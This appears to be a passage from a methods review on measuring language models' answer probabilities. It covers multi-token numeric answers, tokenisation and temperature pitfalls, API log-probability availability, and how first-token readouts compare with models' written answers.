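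He checked the calculation against 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B, which he asked for a random integer from 1 to 30 at a temperature of 0.7. The calculated valid mass was 0.1504, and 0.1442 of the sampled replies were valid. Both methods gave 15 as the top answer, with a probability of 0.579 by calculation and 0.587 by sampling. These differences are consistent with chance. The standard error is about 0.005 for the valid mass and 0.018 for the top answer's probability, which was estimated from only the 720 or so valid replies. The check supports the multiplication, the stop factor and the handling of temperature. It can't detect errors specific to chunking tokenisers, because Qwen3 splits numbers into digits. Ansari also ran it on only one model, with one prompt format.

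A strict stop rule can discard genuine answers. When Ansari asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for a number from 1 to 5 with the prefill "Answer: ", the first digit was "3" with a probability of 0.797. But the model almost never stopped after a number, so the valid mass was below 0.00005. The prefix problem isn't the cause, because no answer on this scale is the beginning of another. If the model went on to write "3 is my choice", the first-token readout was right and the strict rule discarded a genuine answer, but if it wrote "3.7", the readout was wrong. The stop factor alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher who finds a high first-token mass and a low complete-answer mass should read some generated replies.

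Calculating the probabilities of complete answers takes more runs of the model than reading only the first token's probabilities. Ansari runs the model once per spelling, at most 200 times for the integers from 1 to 100. With prompts of about 30 tokens, this takes little compute. For longer prompts, Li and Wagle process the prompt once, store the result and score all the continuations in parallel. With more than 150 options, this takes at most three short steps after the prompt.

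In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) use a simpler version for games in which a model chooses an integer from 0 to 30. When a tokeniser splits "23" into digits, they multiply the probability that the first token is "2" by the probability that "3" follows it. They count a single digit as an answer only if the end-of-sequence token follows, so the probability of "2" does not include that of "20". They describe no such requirement for two-digit answers. This causes no overlap between allowed answers, since none has three digits, but "23.5" would still count as 23.

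Working from the five most probable tokens that an API returns at each position adds a difficulty that a researcher running the model directly can avoid. If the model writes "23" as two tokens, the API shows the second-position probabilities after "2" but not after "1". Finding the probability of 17 then requires another request with "1" already in place. A distribution reconstructed from a single reply is therefore complete only when nearly all the first-position probability is on the digit the model wrote, or on digits that can't begin a longer answer.

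### Using a closing bracket instead

Li and Wagle have the model close its answer with a bracket, so they don't need a general stop rule. Their prompt numbers the options [1], [2] and so on, and their prefill is "Best answer: [". The model can then continue with "1]", "2]" or, for the tenth option, "10]". None of these is the beginning of another, so the researcher can multiply the token probabilities of each continuation and rescale the results. In the 1-to-10 example, the "]" after "1" would replace the stop, and "10]" would have its own probability. The method also allows more options than there are letters in the alphabet, and Li and Wagle used it on a task with 77.

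When an answer has several tokens, rescaling once at the end gives a different result from rescaling at each position. Suppose the first-token probabilities are as before, but after "1" the model writes "0" with probability 0.45, ends the answer with probability 0.05 and does something else with probability 0.50. The complete answers 1, 7, 8 and 10 then have probabilities of 0.015, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.135. These add up to 0.85, so rescaling once at the end gives 10 a share of 16%. Rescaling at each position instead gives "0" 90% of the probability after "1", and 10 gets 27%.

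The 16% is the model's probability of answering 10, given that it gives a complete valid answer. The 27% is its probability of answering 10 when software forces it to choose an allowed token at each step. Rescaling at each position returns the probability of invalid replies that began with "1" to the answers 1 and 10, whereas rescaling at the end spreads it over all the answers. Li and Wagle rescale at each position when they train a model, but use the probabilities of complete answers when they read its answer.

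### Spellings that a readout can miss

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, use a looser rule than Ansari's. They asked models to translate phrases such as "highly likely" into numbers from 0 to 100. For the open models they calculated the probability that the model writes a number *n* and subtracted the probability that another digit follows:

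$$P(n) = p(n) - \sum_{j=0}^{9} p(n, j)$$

In the 1-to-10 example, this gives 0.30 − 0.27 = 0.03 for the answer 1, the same result as the stop factor. The rules differ when something other than a digit follows the number. The table shows how each rule would treat some replies on a scale from 0 to 100. It assumes a digit tokeniser and a list of spellings that contains only plain digits.

| What the model writes | First-token readout | Ansari's stop rule | No further digit |
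|---|---|---|---|
| "7" and nothing else | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| "7", a line break, then an explanation | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| "70" and nothing else | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| "7/10" | 7 | not counted | 7 |
| "7.5" | 7 | not counted | 7 |
| "seven" | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| "-7" | not counted | not counted | not counted |

On a scale from 1 to 10, "7/10" means 7, and a researcher can count it as a spelling of 7. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the same reply could mean 70. "7.5" isn't a whole number, so the researcher has to decide whether to round it, add it to the scale or treat it as invalid. A full stop after the 7 could end the sentence or begin a decimal, so the researcher also has to check the token that follows it.

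Leaving out a spelling such as "x/10" shifts the rescaled shares if the model uses it more for some numbers than for others. For instance, the model might often write "10/10" but rarely "7/10".

Tokenisers treat a leading space in different ways. In many of them, a number with a leading space is a different token from the bare number, which is why Ansari counts both forms. Which form is more likely depends on whether the prompt ends mid-sentence or at the end of a turn. In other tokenisers, the space before a number is a separate token. *Watermark Claims Under Test* found this in Qwen2.5 and, from the token counts, in the two Claude models. If a model with such a tokeniser starts its reply with a space, all the answers share the same first token and the digits come at the next position. A line break before the number causes the same problem. Neither Ansari's formula nor a first-token readout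 counts such a reply unless the researcher lists it as a spelling.

Tokenising a number alone can also give misleading tokens. Llama 2's tokeniser treats the start of any string as the start of a word and adds a marker there, so "1]" gains a token it doesn't have after an opening bracket. Li and Wagle therefore tokenise the prompt and answer together and take the answer's tokens from the result.

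Negative numbers can also share a first token. On a scale from −5 to 5, every negative answer may start with a minus sign, so the first token shows only that the answer is probably negative, since a hyphen could also start a bulleted list. A researcher needs the probability of the minus sign, then of the digit, then of a stop. Number words also need separate entries, including capitalised forms such as "Seven". Some number words begin with others, as "seventeen" does with "seven".

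### Non-standard splits

A chunking tokeniser always encodes "17" as one token, but the model could still produce the same text by writing "1" and then "7". Ansari leaves out these non-standard splits, so his *P(n)* is a lower bound on the probability that the model writes the number. He did not measure the probability of the omitted splits. With a digit tokeniser, *P(n)* omits nothing this way, because the only number tokens are single digits and each number can be split in only one way.

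Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, measured the effect for ordinary text by comparing the probability of the standard split alone with the total probability over all possible splits. A long text has too many splits to score them all, so they estimated the total from a weighted average over 30 sampled splits per passage. They tested a small GPT-2 model and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM.

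In most cases the log-probability per character changed by less than 0.5%. For GPT-2 the change was 0.45% on Wikipedia articles, 1.56% on Twitter posts and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM it was 0.14% on Spanish text and 1.31% on Basque. Non-standard splits mattered most for long, rare words. On Wikipedia, about 90% of the word-like pieces had the standard split more than 99.9% of the time.

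These percentages describe log-probabilities, so they don't directly measure how much probability a rating loses. On Wikipedia, the GPT-2 difference was 0.005 bits per character. If the same rate applied to a two-digit answer, including every split would raise its probability by about 0.7%. At the rate for the transcribed speeches, the increase would be about 3%. Numbers below 100 are short and common, which suggests a small effect, but Chirkova and colleagues did not measure it for short numeric answers. A two-digit number has only two possible splits, so a researcher can score both directly.

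### Word boundaries and prompt endings

The stop factor is a special case of a general correction. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) covers tokenisers that mark where words begin, usually by including the preceding space in the token. After " mark", a model might start a new word, or it might add "er" and write "marker". The probability of the token " mark" includes both possibilities, so it is higher than the probability of the word "mark".

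They prove what the correct value is. Let *c* be the text so far, *s* the tokens of the word *w*, and *B* the set of tokens that begin a new word, together with the end of the text. Then

$$P(w \mid c) = P(s \mid c) \times \frac{\sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid c, s)}{\sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word is over, which plays the same role as the stop factor. The denominator is the probability that a new word begins after the existing text. It is the same for every candidate answer, so it cancels when a researcher rescales. The numerator varies because some answers are more likely to continue than others, so it remains after rescaling. Tokenisers that mark the ends of words don't need this correction, since the last token already shows that the word is complete. Li and Wagle's closing bracket has the same effect.

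Pimentel and Meister applied the correction to earlier research on reading times and word lengths. It changed the measured quantities by small but statistically significant amounts and did not change the studies' conclusions. The correction can change numeric answers much more. In the 1-to-10 example, it cuts the probability of 1 from 0.30 to 0.03.

The end of the prompt can also change the next token's probability. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, prove this with a language that has only the letters A and B. The tokeniser has the tokens "A", "B" and "AA", and always uses the longest one that fits. Suppose a B follows an A 30% of the time. If the prompt is the single token "A", a perfectly trained model predicts "B" with probability 1 instead of 0.3. If another A had followed, the tokeniser would have produced "AA",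 so the training data, however large, contains no case in which the token "A" comes before another A.

The same applies to numbers when the tokeniser groups digits together. If a prefill ends in "Rating: 1", the model is unlikely to continue with the token "0", even if 10 is the obvious rating, because "10" was a single token in training. The researcher should end the prefill before the number and read the probability of the token "10". Calculating that probability as "1" followed by "0" would measure the rare two-token split and miss the common single token.

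Phan and colleagues correct the bias without retraining. Their method goes back to the last token in the prompt that cannot be part of a longer token, then adds up the probabilities of all the standard ways to continue through the remaining characters. They tested it on a small model trained on artificial text in which each letter depended on the previous three. The method recovered the true letter probabilities, while reading the next token directly gave badly biased results. They also argue that researchers should not evaluate models on non-standard splits, because such splits never appear in training. Chirkova and colleagues found that real models still give these splits some probability, though usually not much.

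A trailing space, as in the prefill "Answer: ", can cause a similar problem. If the tokeniser normally joins the space to the number, a bare digit after the space is a non-standard split. If it joins spaces to words but not to numbers, a digit after the space is a standard split and a word is not. In the second case, the prefill makes a number likely partly because of the tokeniser, so a high valid mass is weaker evidence that the model would have given a number anyway. Belem and colleagues dropped Llama 2 and a larger Gemma model after finding them particularly sensitive to spaces in the prompt.

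Li and Wagle suggest tokenising the prompt alone, then with each answer attached, and checking that the prompt's tokens stay the same. If they change, the tokeniser has merged the end of the prompt with the start of the answer. Ending the prefill with an opening bracket prevented this in all the tokenisers they examined.

### Temperature over several tokens

Temperature applies to every token the model chooses, so a calculation for multi-token answers has to include it at each position. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. In the 1-to-10 example, the first-token probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 become 0.265, 0.471 and 0.265. After "1", the probability of "0" rises from 0.9 to 0.988. The probability of 10 is therefore 0.265 × 0.988, or about 0.261.

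Applying the same temperature to the final distribution over the four answers gives a different result. Squaring the probabilities of 1, 7, 8 and 10 gives 0.0009, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0729, and rescaling these gives 10 a probability of 0.225. This method treats the four answers as a single choice, whereas the model first chooses among three digits and then, after a "1", chooses between stopping and adding "0". Ansari therefore recalculates the probabilities at each position for every temperature he tests.

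The same difference can change the top answer when the temperature approaches zero. Suppose a model's first token is "1" 50% of the time, "7" 40% of the time and "8" 10% of the time, and "0" follows "1" 60% of the time. The most probable complete answer is 7, at 40%, while 10 has a probability of 30%. Greedy decoding still produces 10, because it picks the most probable token at each step, first "1" and then "0".

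If every answer is one token, with a single spelling and no stop factor, the order does not matter. A researcher can apply the temperature to the whole vocabulary and then keep the allowed tokens, or keep the allowed tokens first, and will get the same renormalised distribution. In both cases each answer's share is

$$\frac{P(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in A} P(j)^{1/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature and *A* is the answer set. The valid mass can still change, because temperature also shifts probability between allowed and other tokens.

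If an answer has two spellings, it again matters whether you apply the temperature before or after adding their probabilities. Suppose "7" and " 7" are single tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and "8" has 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the answers 7 and 8 are equally likely. At 0.5, squaring the token probabilities gives 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, so 7 gets a third of the total and 8 gets two thirds. Adding the probabilities of the two spellings before applying the temperature would wrongly leave the answers equally likely.

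### Choosing a scale

A scale from 0 to 9, or a shorter one such as 1 to 5, avoids the prefix problem under both kinds of tokeniser, because each answer is a single digit and no answer is the start of another. The researcher still has to check for leading spaces, decimals and replies outside the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 10, a digit tokeniser starts both 1 and 10 with the token "1", while a tokeniser that keeps "10" whole gives them different tokens. A first-token readout could therefore make a Qwen model seem harsher than a Llama 3 model even if both wrote the same ratings. The overlap is much worse on a scale from 0 to 100. Under a digit tokeniser, "8" could begin 8 or any number from 80 to 89, and "1" could begin 1, 10 to 19 or 100. A readout that searches the first-token probabilities for all the numbers from 0 to 100 would find only single digits, so it would never give an expected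 score above 9.

Asking for a probability between 0 and 1 is no better. Most answers start with "0", and "0.7" is the beginning of "0.75". The researcher also has to decide whether to count ".7" and "0.70" as spellings of 0.7.

Longer scales can still work if each answer starts with a different digit. This is true of Guo and colleagues' forecasts of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and of the choices 0, 15 and 30 in one version of the games that Montero-Porras and colleagues studied. The first digit then identifies the answer if the model gives only answers on the list. If it might write 3 instead of 30, the researcher still needs the rest of the number.

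Belem and colleagues needed the full range from 0 to 100. They confirmed that OpenAI's tokenisers gave each of these numbers its own token, so they could read the numbers directly from the 20 most probable tokens that the API returned. For open models, they calculated each number's probability with the subtraction formula, which took 101 model calls per question. This took about nine days for 900 examples on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so they reported that model's greedy answers instead. When they did calculate a distribution, they put all the probability outside the range in a separate category rather than rescaling the probabilities within the range to sum to 1.

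Their paper describes Llama 3 as splitting numbers into single digits, but the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* show that it encodes 10, 99 and 100 as one token each. The effect of this mistake depends on how their code scored the numbers. If it used the tokeniser's own encoding of "75", the mistake would barely change the result, because the subtraction formula removes very little when another digit rarely follows. If it scored "7" and then "5", it would have measured a non-standard split and missed nearly all of the probability of 75.

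## What model providers and software let one read

Researchers who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can read the logit of every token at every position. If they instead use a company's model through an API, the interface that programs use to send it prompts, they can see at most the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the most probable tokens, usually the top 5 or 20. Some models return no log-probabilities.

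### Which models return probabilities

OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for 20 works on GPT-4.1 nano, a non-reasoning model. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has withheld log-probabilities for its reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview.

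Some later GPT-5 models do return token probabilities if the researcher sets the reasoning effort to "none". Montero-Porras and colleagues used this setting with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, reading the probabilities of five tokens at a time. A user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got probabilities for 20 tokens from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed without a useful error message.

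GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, has no "none" setting for reasoning; OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only levels from "low" to "max". *GPT-6 Astra 一覽*, a page by the reseller CometAPI, reports that OpenAI advises developers to remove the log-probabilities and temperature parameters. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many companies' models, also notes that OpenAI rejects a temperature setting for Astra. The evidence on log-probabilities is second-hand, but it suggests that nobody outside OpenAI can take a first-token readout from Astra.

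| Model | Tokens per position | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the researcher's own computer | All | None |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, through its API | 20 | Temperature above 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | Reasoning off |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 (a request for 20 failed) | Reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1 | At least 5 | Reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently none | Reasoning is always on |

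OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also lists two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The rules have differed even between versions of GPT-5.4, so a researcher should send a test request before planning a study around either of these models or one from another company.

### When an allowed answer is missing

A short list can leave out an answer that the model might well give. For example, suppose a model rates a text from 1 to 5, and the API returns only the five most likely tokens. The model gives "5" a probability of 0.36, "4" 0.20, "3" 0.12, "The" 0.10, "2" 0.08 and "1" 0.06, and spreads the remaining 0.08 thinly over many other tokens. "The" takes one of the five places, so "1" is missing. Renormalising over all five ratings gives an expected score of 3.88, but renormalising over the four listed ratings gives 4.11. The error is upwards because the missing rating is the lowest.

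The list does limit how large the error can be. A missing answer can't be more probable than the last token on the list, which has 0.08 here. It also can't exceed the residual mass, the probability that the list leaves unaccounted for, which is 0.14. In general, let *q* be the smallest probability on the list, *r* the residual mass, *K* the number of missing answers and *U* their total probability. Then

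$$U \le \min(r, Kq)$$

If the listed answers have total probability *S*, the missing ones should have a share of *U*/(*S* + *U*) after rescaling. This share is also the total variation distance between the distribution over the listed answers and the full one, because the listed answers keep their ratios. In the example, the share is at most 0.08/0.84, or 0.095, and its true value is 0.073. The expected score must lie between 3.81 and 4.11, a range that a researcher can report without guessing the missing probability.

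Longer lists reduce this problem. If an answer is missing from a list of the *k* most probable tokens, each of those tokens is at least as probable as the answer, so the answer's probability is at most 1/(*k* + 1). This limit is 17% for a list of 5, 4.8% for 20 and 0.5% for 200. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) requested 200 tokens from small open-weight models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, at least one option letter was still missing in 21% of cases, but the missing letters had negligible probability.

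### Rules for filling the gap

The table applies three rules to the example. Each assigns a probability to the missing "1" and then rescales.

| Treatment | Probability given to "1" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 3.88 |
| Missing answer counts as zero | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 4.11 |
| Missing answer gets the residual mass | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 3.62 |
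| Residual mass with a cap | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 3.81 |

Counting missing answers as zero assumes that the model would never give them. That assumption is nearly true if the least likely token on the list is very improbable, but when the list is short, counting them as zero makes the model look more certain than it is.

The second rule divides the residual mass equally among the missing answers. It assumes that no other unlisted token has any probability. In the example, it gives "1" more probability than "3", which is impossible, since "3" is on the list and "1" isn't.

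*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses a capped version and credits the residual-mass approach to Santurkar and colleagues (2023). Each missing option gets either an equal share of the residual mass or the probability of the least likely valid option on the list, whichever is smaller. The cap works well in the example because the least likely valid option, "2", is also the last token on the list. With a list of 20 tokens, the cap can be far too high. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, D is missing, the last of the 20 tokens has 0.0005, and the residual mass is 0.01. D can have at most 0.0005, but the rule gives it 0.01, twenty times as much. Using the smallest probability of any listed token as the cap would fix this.

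If no valid option appears on the list, the same paper assigns all the options equal probability, even though the list gives no information about their relative probabilities. Anyone who later sees only the rescaled distributions can't tell these cases from ones where the model gave the options equal probability, so it would be safer to mark them as missing.

Montero-Porras and colleagues never fill in missing values. They exclude cases in which coverage, the total probability of the valid answers on the list, is below 0.90. In the remaining cases, up to 10% of the probability may be elsewhere, so the mean could be off by as much as 3 on their scale from 0 to 30.

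Excluding cases with low coverage is sound only if they resemble the ones that remain, which is doubtful here. If a model with one token per number spread its probability equally over the 31 choices, a list of five would cover only 16% of it, while a model that always chose the same number would pass easily. Montero-Porras and colleagues acknowledge that models with spread-out distributions may fall below the threshold. Averages over the remaining cases will therefore make models look more decided than they are. Coverage can also be low because the model puts probability on tokens that aren't valid answers. In the rating example, coverage is 0.76, and adding the missing "1" would raise it only to 0.82, because the rest is on tokens that aren't ratings.

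### Before or after temperature

Even a complete list of probabilities can be misleading if the software changed them before reporting them. Raw probabilities are computed directly from the model's logits, while processed probabilities also reflect generation settings such as temperature, truncation and any constraint on the answer. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the software draws one. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability reaches *p*. The table shows how each setting would change the probabilities in the rating example if the researcher could see every token.

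| Applied before reporting | Share of 5 among the ratings | Expected score | Apparent valid mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 3.88 | 0.82 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.47 | 0.95 |
| Temperature of 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Top-p of 0.85 | 0.47 | 4.11 | 0.88 |
| Only ratings allowed | 0.44 | 3.88 | 1 |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to notice because the ratings keep their correct shares. But the valid mass is always 1, regardless of what the model would have written without the constraint.

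Providers differ in what they report. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) requested the top 20 tokens from three commercial models at a temperature of 0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a one-hot distribution, with all the probability on one token, so they read it at a temperature of 1 instead. GPT-4o's distributions were still spread out at 0, with an average entropy of about 0.29 on a scale from 0 (one-hot) to 1 (uniform). DeepSeek probably applies the temperature before reporting the probabilities, while OpenAI doesn't. If all three models had been read at 0, this difference in reporting would have looked like a difference in how certain the models were.

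Karmakar and Chatterjee's results give similar indirect evidence about vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. They ran version 0.17.0 at a temperature of 0 and measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B answered 23% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. If vLLM had reported one-hot distributions, the model's confidence would always have been 100%, giving an error of 0.77. The measured error was 0.085, so vLLM must have reported probabilities from before the temperature step. The results don't show whether truncation or answer constraints would have changed those probabilities.

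A researcher can check whether the software reports raw or processed probabilities by sending the same prompt at two temperatures. If the ratio between the probabilities of two listed tokens changes, they are processed. The two kinds are the same when the temperature is 1 and there is no truncation or constraint. A researcher can also undo a temperature *T* above 0 by raising each answer's probability to the power *T* and rescaling, provided that every answer is on the list. The raw probabilities can't be recovered from processed ones at a temperature of 0.

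Someone who stores the logits avoids these problems. Ansari ran the model once for each candidate answer and calculated from those runs how 29 combinations of temperature and truncation would affect his random integers. He applied the temperature before truncating. The order matters because a low temperature concentrates the probability, so top-p then keeps fewer tokens.

### Confidence with and without rescaling

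Researchers also choose how to turn these probabilities into a confidence score. Karmakar and Chatterjee compare two definitions that other papers report under the same name. One is the original first-token probability of the predicted answer, and the other is that probability rescaled over the valid answers on the list. They calculated calibration error both ways for 125 combinations of five models, five datasets and five prompt wordings, with 500 examples in each combination. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The gap was widest, at 0.247, for prompts with three worked examples.

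The difference was largest for Mistral-7B on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The error was 0.891 without rescaling and 0.066 with it. Rescaling can only raise confidence, so the model must have been right about nine times in ten while giving its answer very little probability at the first position. The unrescaled score makes a format problem look like extreme underconfidence, even though the model gave one answer much more probability than the other.

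Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the rescaled score for comparing papers, and ask researchers to state which definition they used. But the rescaled score alone doesn't show whether the valid mass, the total probability of the listed answers, is low. Reporting both scores is better, because dividing the unrescaled score by the rescaled one gives the valid mass.

### The same model on two machines

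Even raw probabilities vary slightly with the computer that calculates them. Ansari ran the same models and prompts on an Nvidia graphics card and a Mac Mini, which used different software and number formats. The graphics card used bfloat16 and the Mac used float16. Both formats have 16 bits, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of values with less precision. Near 20, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, and neighbouring float16 numbers are about 0.016 apart. The resulting rounding errors build up over the many steps of a model's calculation.

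Across 3,715 combinations of model, prompt and sampling settings, the median total variation distance between the two machines' distributions was 0.0167. The machines had the same top answer in 96.2% of them. Ansari compared greedy decoding separately in 125 cases, and the machines agreed in 117 (93.6%). In at least one of the other eight, the distance was 1.

The disagreements come from near-ties. Suppose two answers share all the probability, and the first has a logit 0.1 higher than the second on one machine and 0.1 lower on the other. At a temperature of 1, the first answer has a probability of 52.5% on one machine and 47.5% on the other, a distance of 0.05. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies the logit difference by ten, so the probabilities become 73% and 27% and the distance 0.46. Greedy decoding picks a different answer on each machine, so the distance is 1. Ansari's results fit this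 pattern. At a temperature of 0.1, the median distance was zero, but one combination in ten differed by more than 0.16. At a temperature of 1, the median was 0.019 and only one in ten exceeded 0.05.

This is a reason to read the distribution rather than record the greedy answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, a distance of 0.019 can change the expected score by at most 0.08, while a flipped greedy answer changes the rating by at least one point.

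Like greedy decoding, top-p is sensitive to rounding, which can decide whether it keeps a borderline token. In Ansari's test of Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7, the top answer had almost the same probability on two machines, 0.579 and 0.581. After top-p of 0.95, the first machine kept 5 of the 30 integers and gave the top answer a probability of 0.799, while the second kept 11 and gave it 0.683.

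The agreement figures exclude the worst discrepancy, in which three Gemma 3 models returned no valid probabilities on the Mac. Ansari did not diagnose the cause. He also changed the hardware, software and number format together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the differences.

API users can't hold any of these fixed, and may eventually lose access to the model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat Montero-Porras and colleagues' readings of it through OpenAI's API.

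## Comparison with the answers models write

A readout gives the exact probability of each answer's first token. If a model gives "B" a probability of 0.6, about 60% of replies sampled at a temperature of 1 will open with "B". *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that token probabilities can therefore approximate how often each answer would appear if the same prompt were sent many times. This holds as long as the first token is the answer, so comparing the readout with written answers mostly checks what follows that token.

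### The mismatch studies of 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They tested six instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral AI, on 414 survey questions about public issues and on the exam questions in MMLU. They asked each survey question ten times with the options in different orders. The readout was the most probable option letter at the first position. To get the written answer, they generated a reply by greedy decoding and used a classifier to identify the option the model had chosen. On the survey questions, the classifier agreed with human labels 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

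On the survey questions, the answer read from next-token probabilities differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The results on MMLU were similar.

| Model | Accuracy of first-token readout | Accuracy of written answers | Gap in points | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 41.0% | 6.1 | 51.4% |
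| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 7.4 | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 1.7 | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.2% | 52.0% | 0.8 | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.4 | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 0.4 | 9.0% |

Comparing accuracy misses much of the disagreement between the readout and the written answers. For Mistral 7B v0.1, their accuracies are less than a percentage point apart, but the answers differ on about one question in seven. In some of these cases only the readout is correct, in some only the written answer is, and in others both are wrong, so the disagreements have little net effect on accuracy.

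One reason the letter probabilities can disagree with the written answer is that the model may open its reply with a phrase instead of a letter. In an example from the paper, a model asked how much it worries about a terrorist attack writes "Sure!", introduces its response and chooses A, but the most probable letter at the first position is C. The letter probabilities at that position describe only the rare replies that start with the answer, and those replies may not favour the same option.

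Refusals also make the readout differ from the written answers. Llama2-7b-Chat refused as many as 51.4% of the survey questions. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero there. The readout still produced a letter for each of those questions and got credit for the correct ones.

The third cause was the prompt. One version included a sample question with the sample answer "C". With that prompt, the readout for Llama2-70b-Chat was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the readout and the written answers shifted towards A and B, so the sample answer had affected the written answers too, though less strongly.

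Written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. The paper measures this with the entropy of a model's answers over the ten orders, where zero means the same answer every time. For Llama2-7b-Chat under the loosest instruction, the entropy was 1.19 for the readout and 0.41 for the written answers. Written answers were more consistent for five of the six models, all but Mixtral. Refusals may account for part of the difference, since a model that refuses a question in every order has an entropy of zero.

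The follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers when the two disagreed, and that this advantage grew the more often they disagreed. When they disagreed more than 50% of the time, written answers were more robust to reordering the options than even first-token probabilities corrected for a model's preference for particular letters.

Mismatch rates compare only the top answers, so they don't measure how far the readout's probabilities are from the frequencies of the model's written answers. Suppose a readout gives A 51% and B 49%, and the model writes A 49% of the time and B 51%. That counts as a mismatch, although the total variation distance is only 0.02. If the readout gives A 55% and the model writes A 95% of the time, the top answers match but the distance is 0.40.

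### Newer models

In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a fable's moral from five options. On a sample of 100 fables, they compared a first token drawn at a temperature of 1 with the most probable option letter. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% with the drawn token and 71.0% with the most probable letter, while GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%, respectively. These differences are within the variation between runs.

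This is limited evidence of agreement, because both methods read only the first token and would miss a reply that opens with one letter but gives a different final answer. The result does suggest that the distributions were concentrated. If the models had typically given their most probable letter a probability of 0.7, random draws would have picked a different letter 30% of the time, and accuracy would probably have fallen well below that of always choosing the most probable letter.

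Guo and colleagues report a closer match as a side result of their forecasting study. Three Qwen3 models read short notes and answered a multiple-choice question about each of 240 passages. The most probable letter matched the greedily decoded answer whenever the reply contained an identifiable answer. Scoring the letters with a leading space, rather than without one, changed the chosen option on 2% to 4% of the passages.

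On the forecasting prompt, the same three models answered the quoted exam question first on 62 or 63 of 64 items. The forecast usually followed within 16 tokens, but a first-token readout misses it. A model that passes the comparison with one prompt can therefore fail it with another, so a mismatch rate applies only to the combination of model and prompt on which it was measured.

These tests compare single answers. Ansari's check of Qwen3-0.6B went further by comparing probabilities with answer frequencies in 5,000 sampled replies, but it tested complete answers with a stop factor rather than first tokens.

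The written answer also depends on how a researcher extracts it. Karmakar and Chatterjee take the first character of the reply's first non-empty line if it is a valid option letter, and otherwise search for a standalone letter. This works for a model that replies with a bare letter. But with ten options, the rule would count "Based on the passage, the answer is D" as B and "Considering the evidence, D" as C. Two methods that make the same mistake will agree, so a comparison needs a person to read some of the replies.

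### Where in the reply to read

Many current models open their replies with a reasoning tag, which leaves almost no probability on the valid answers at the first position, as Ansari found with Qwen3-0.6B. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that neither of their first-token confidence scores measures the probability of the final answer line a model writes after reasoning.

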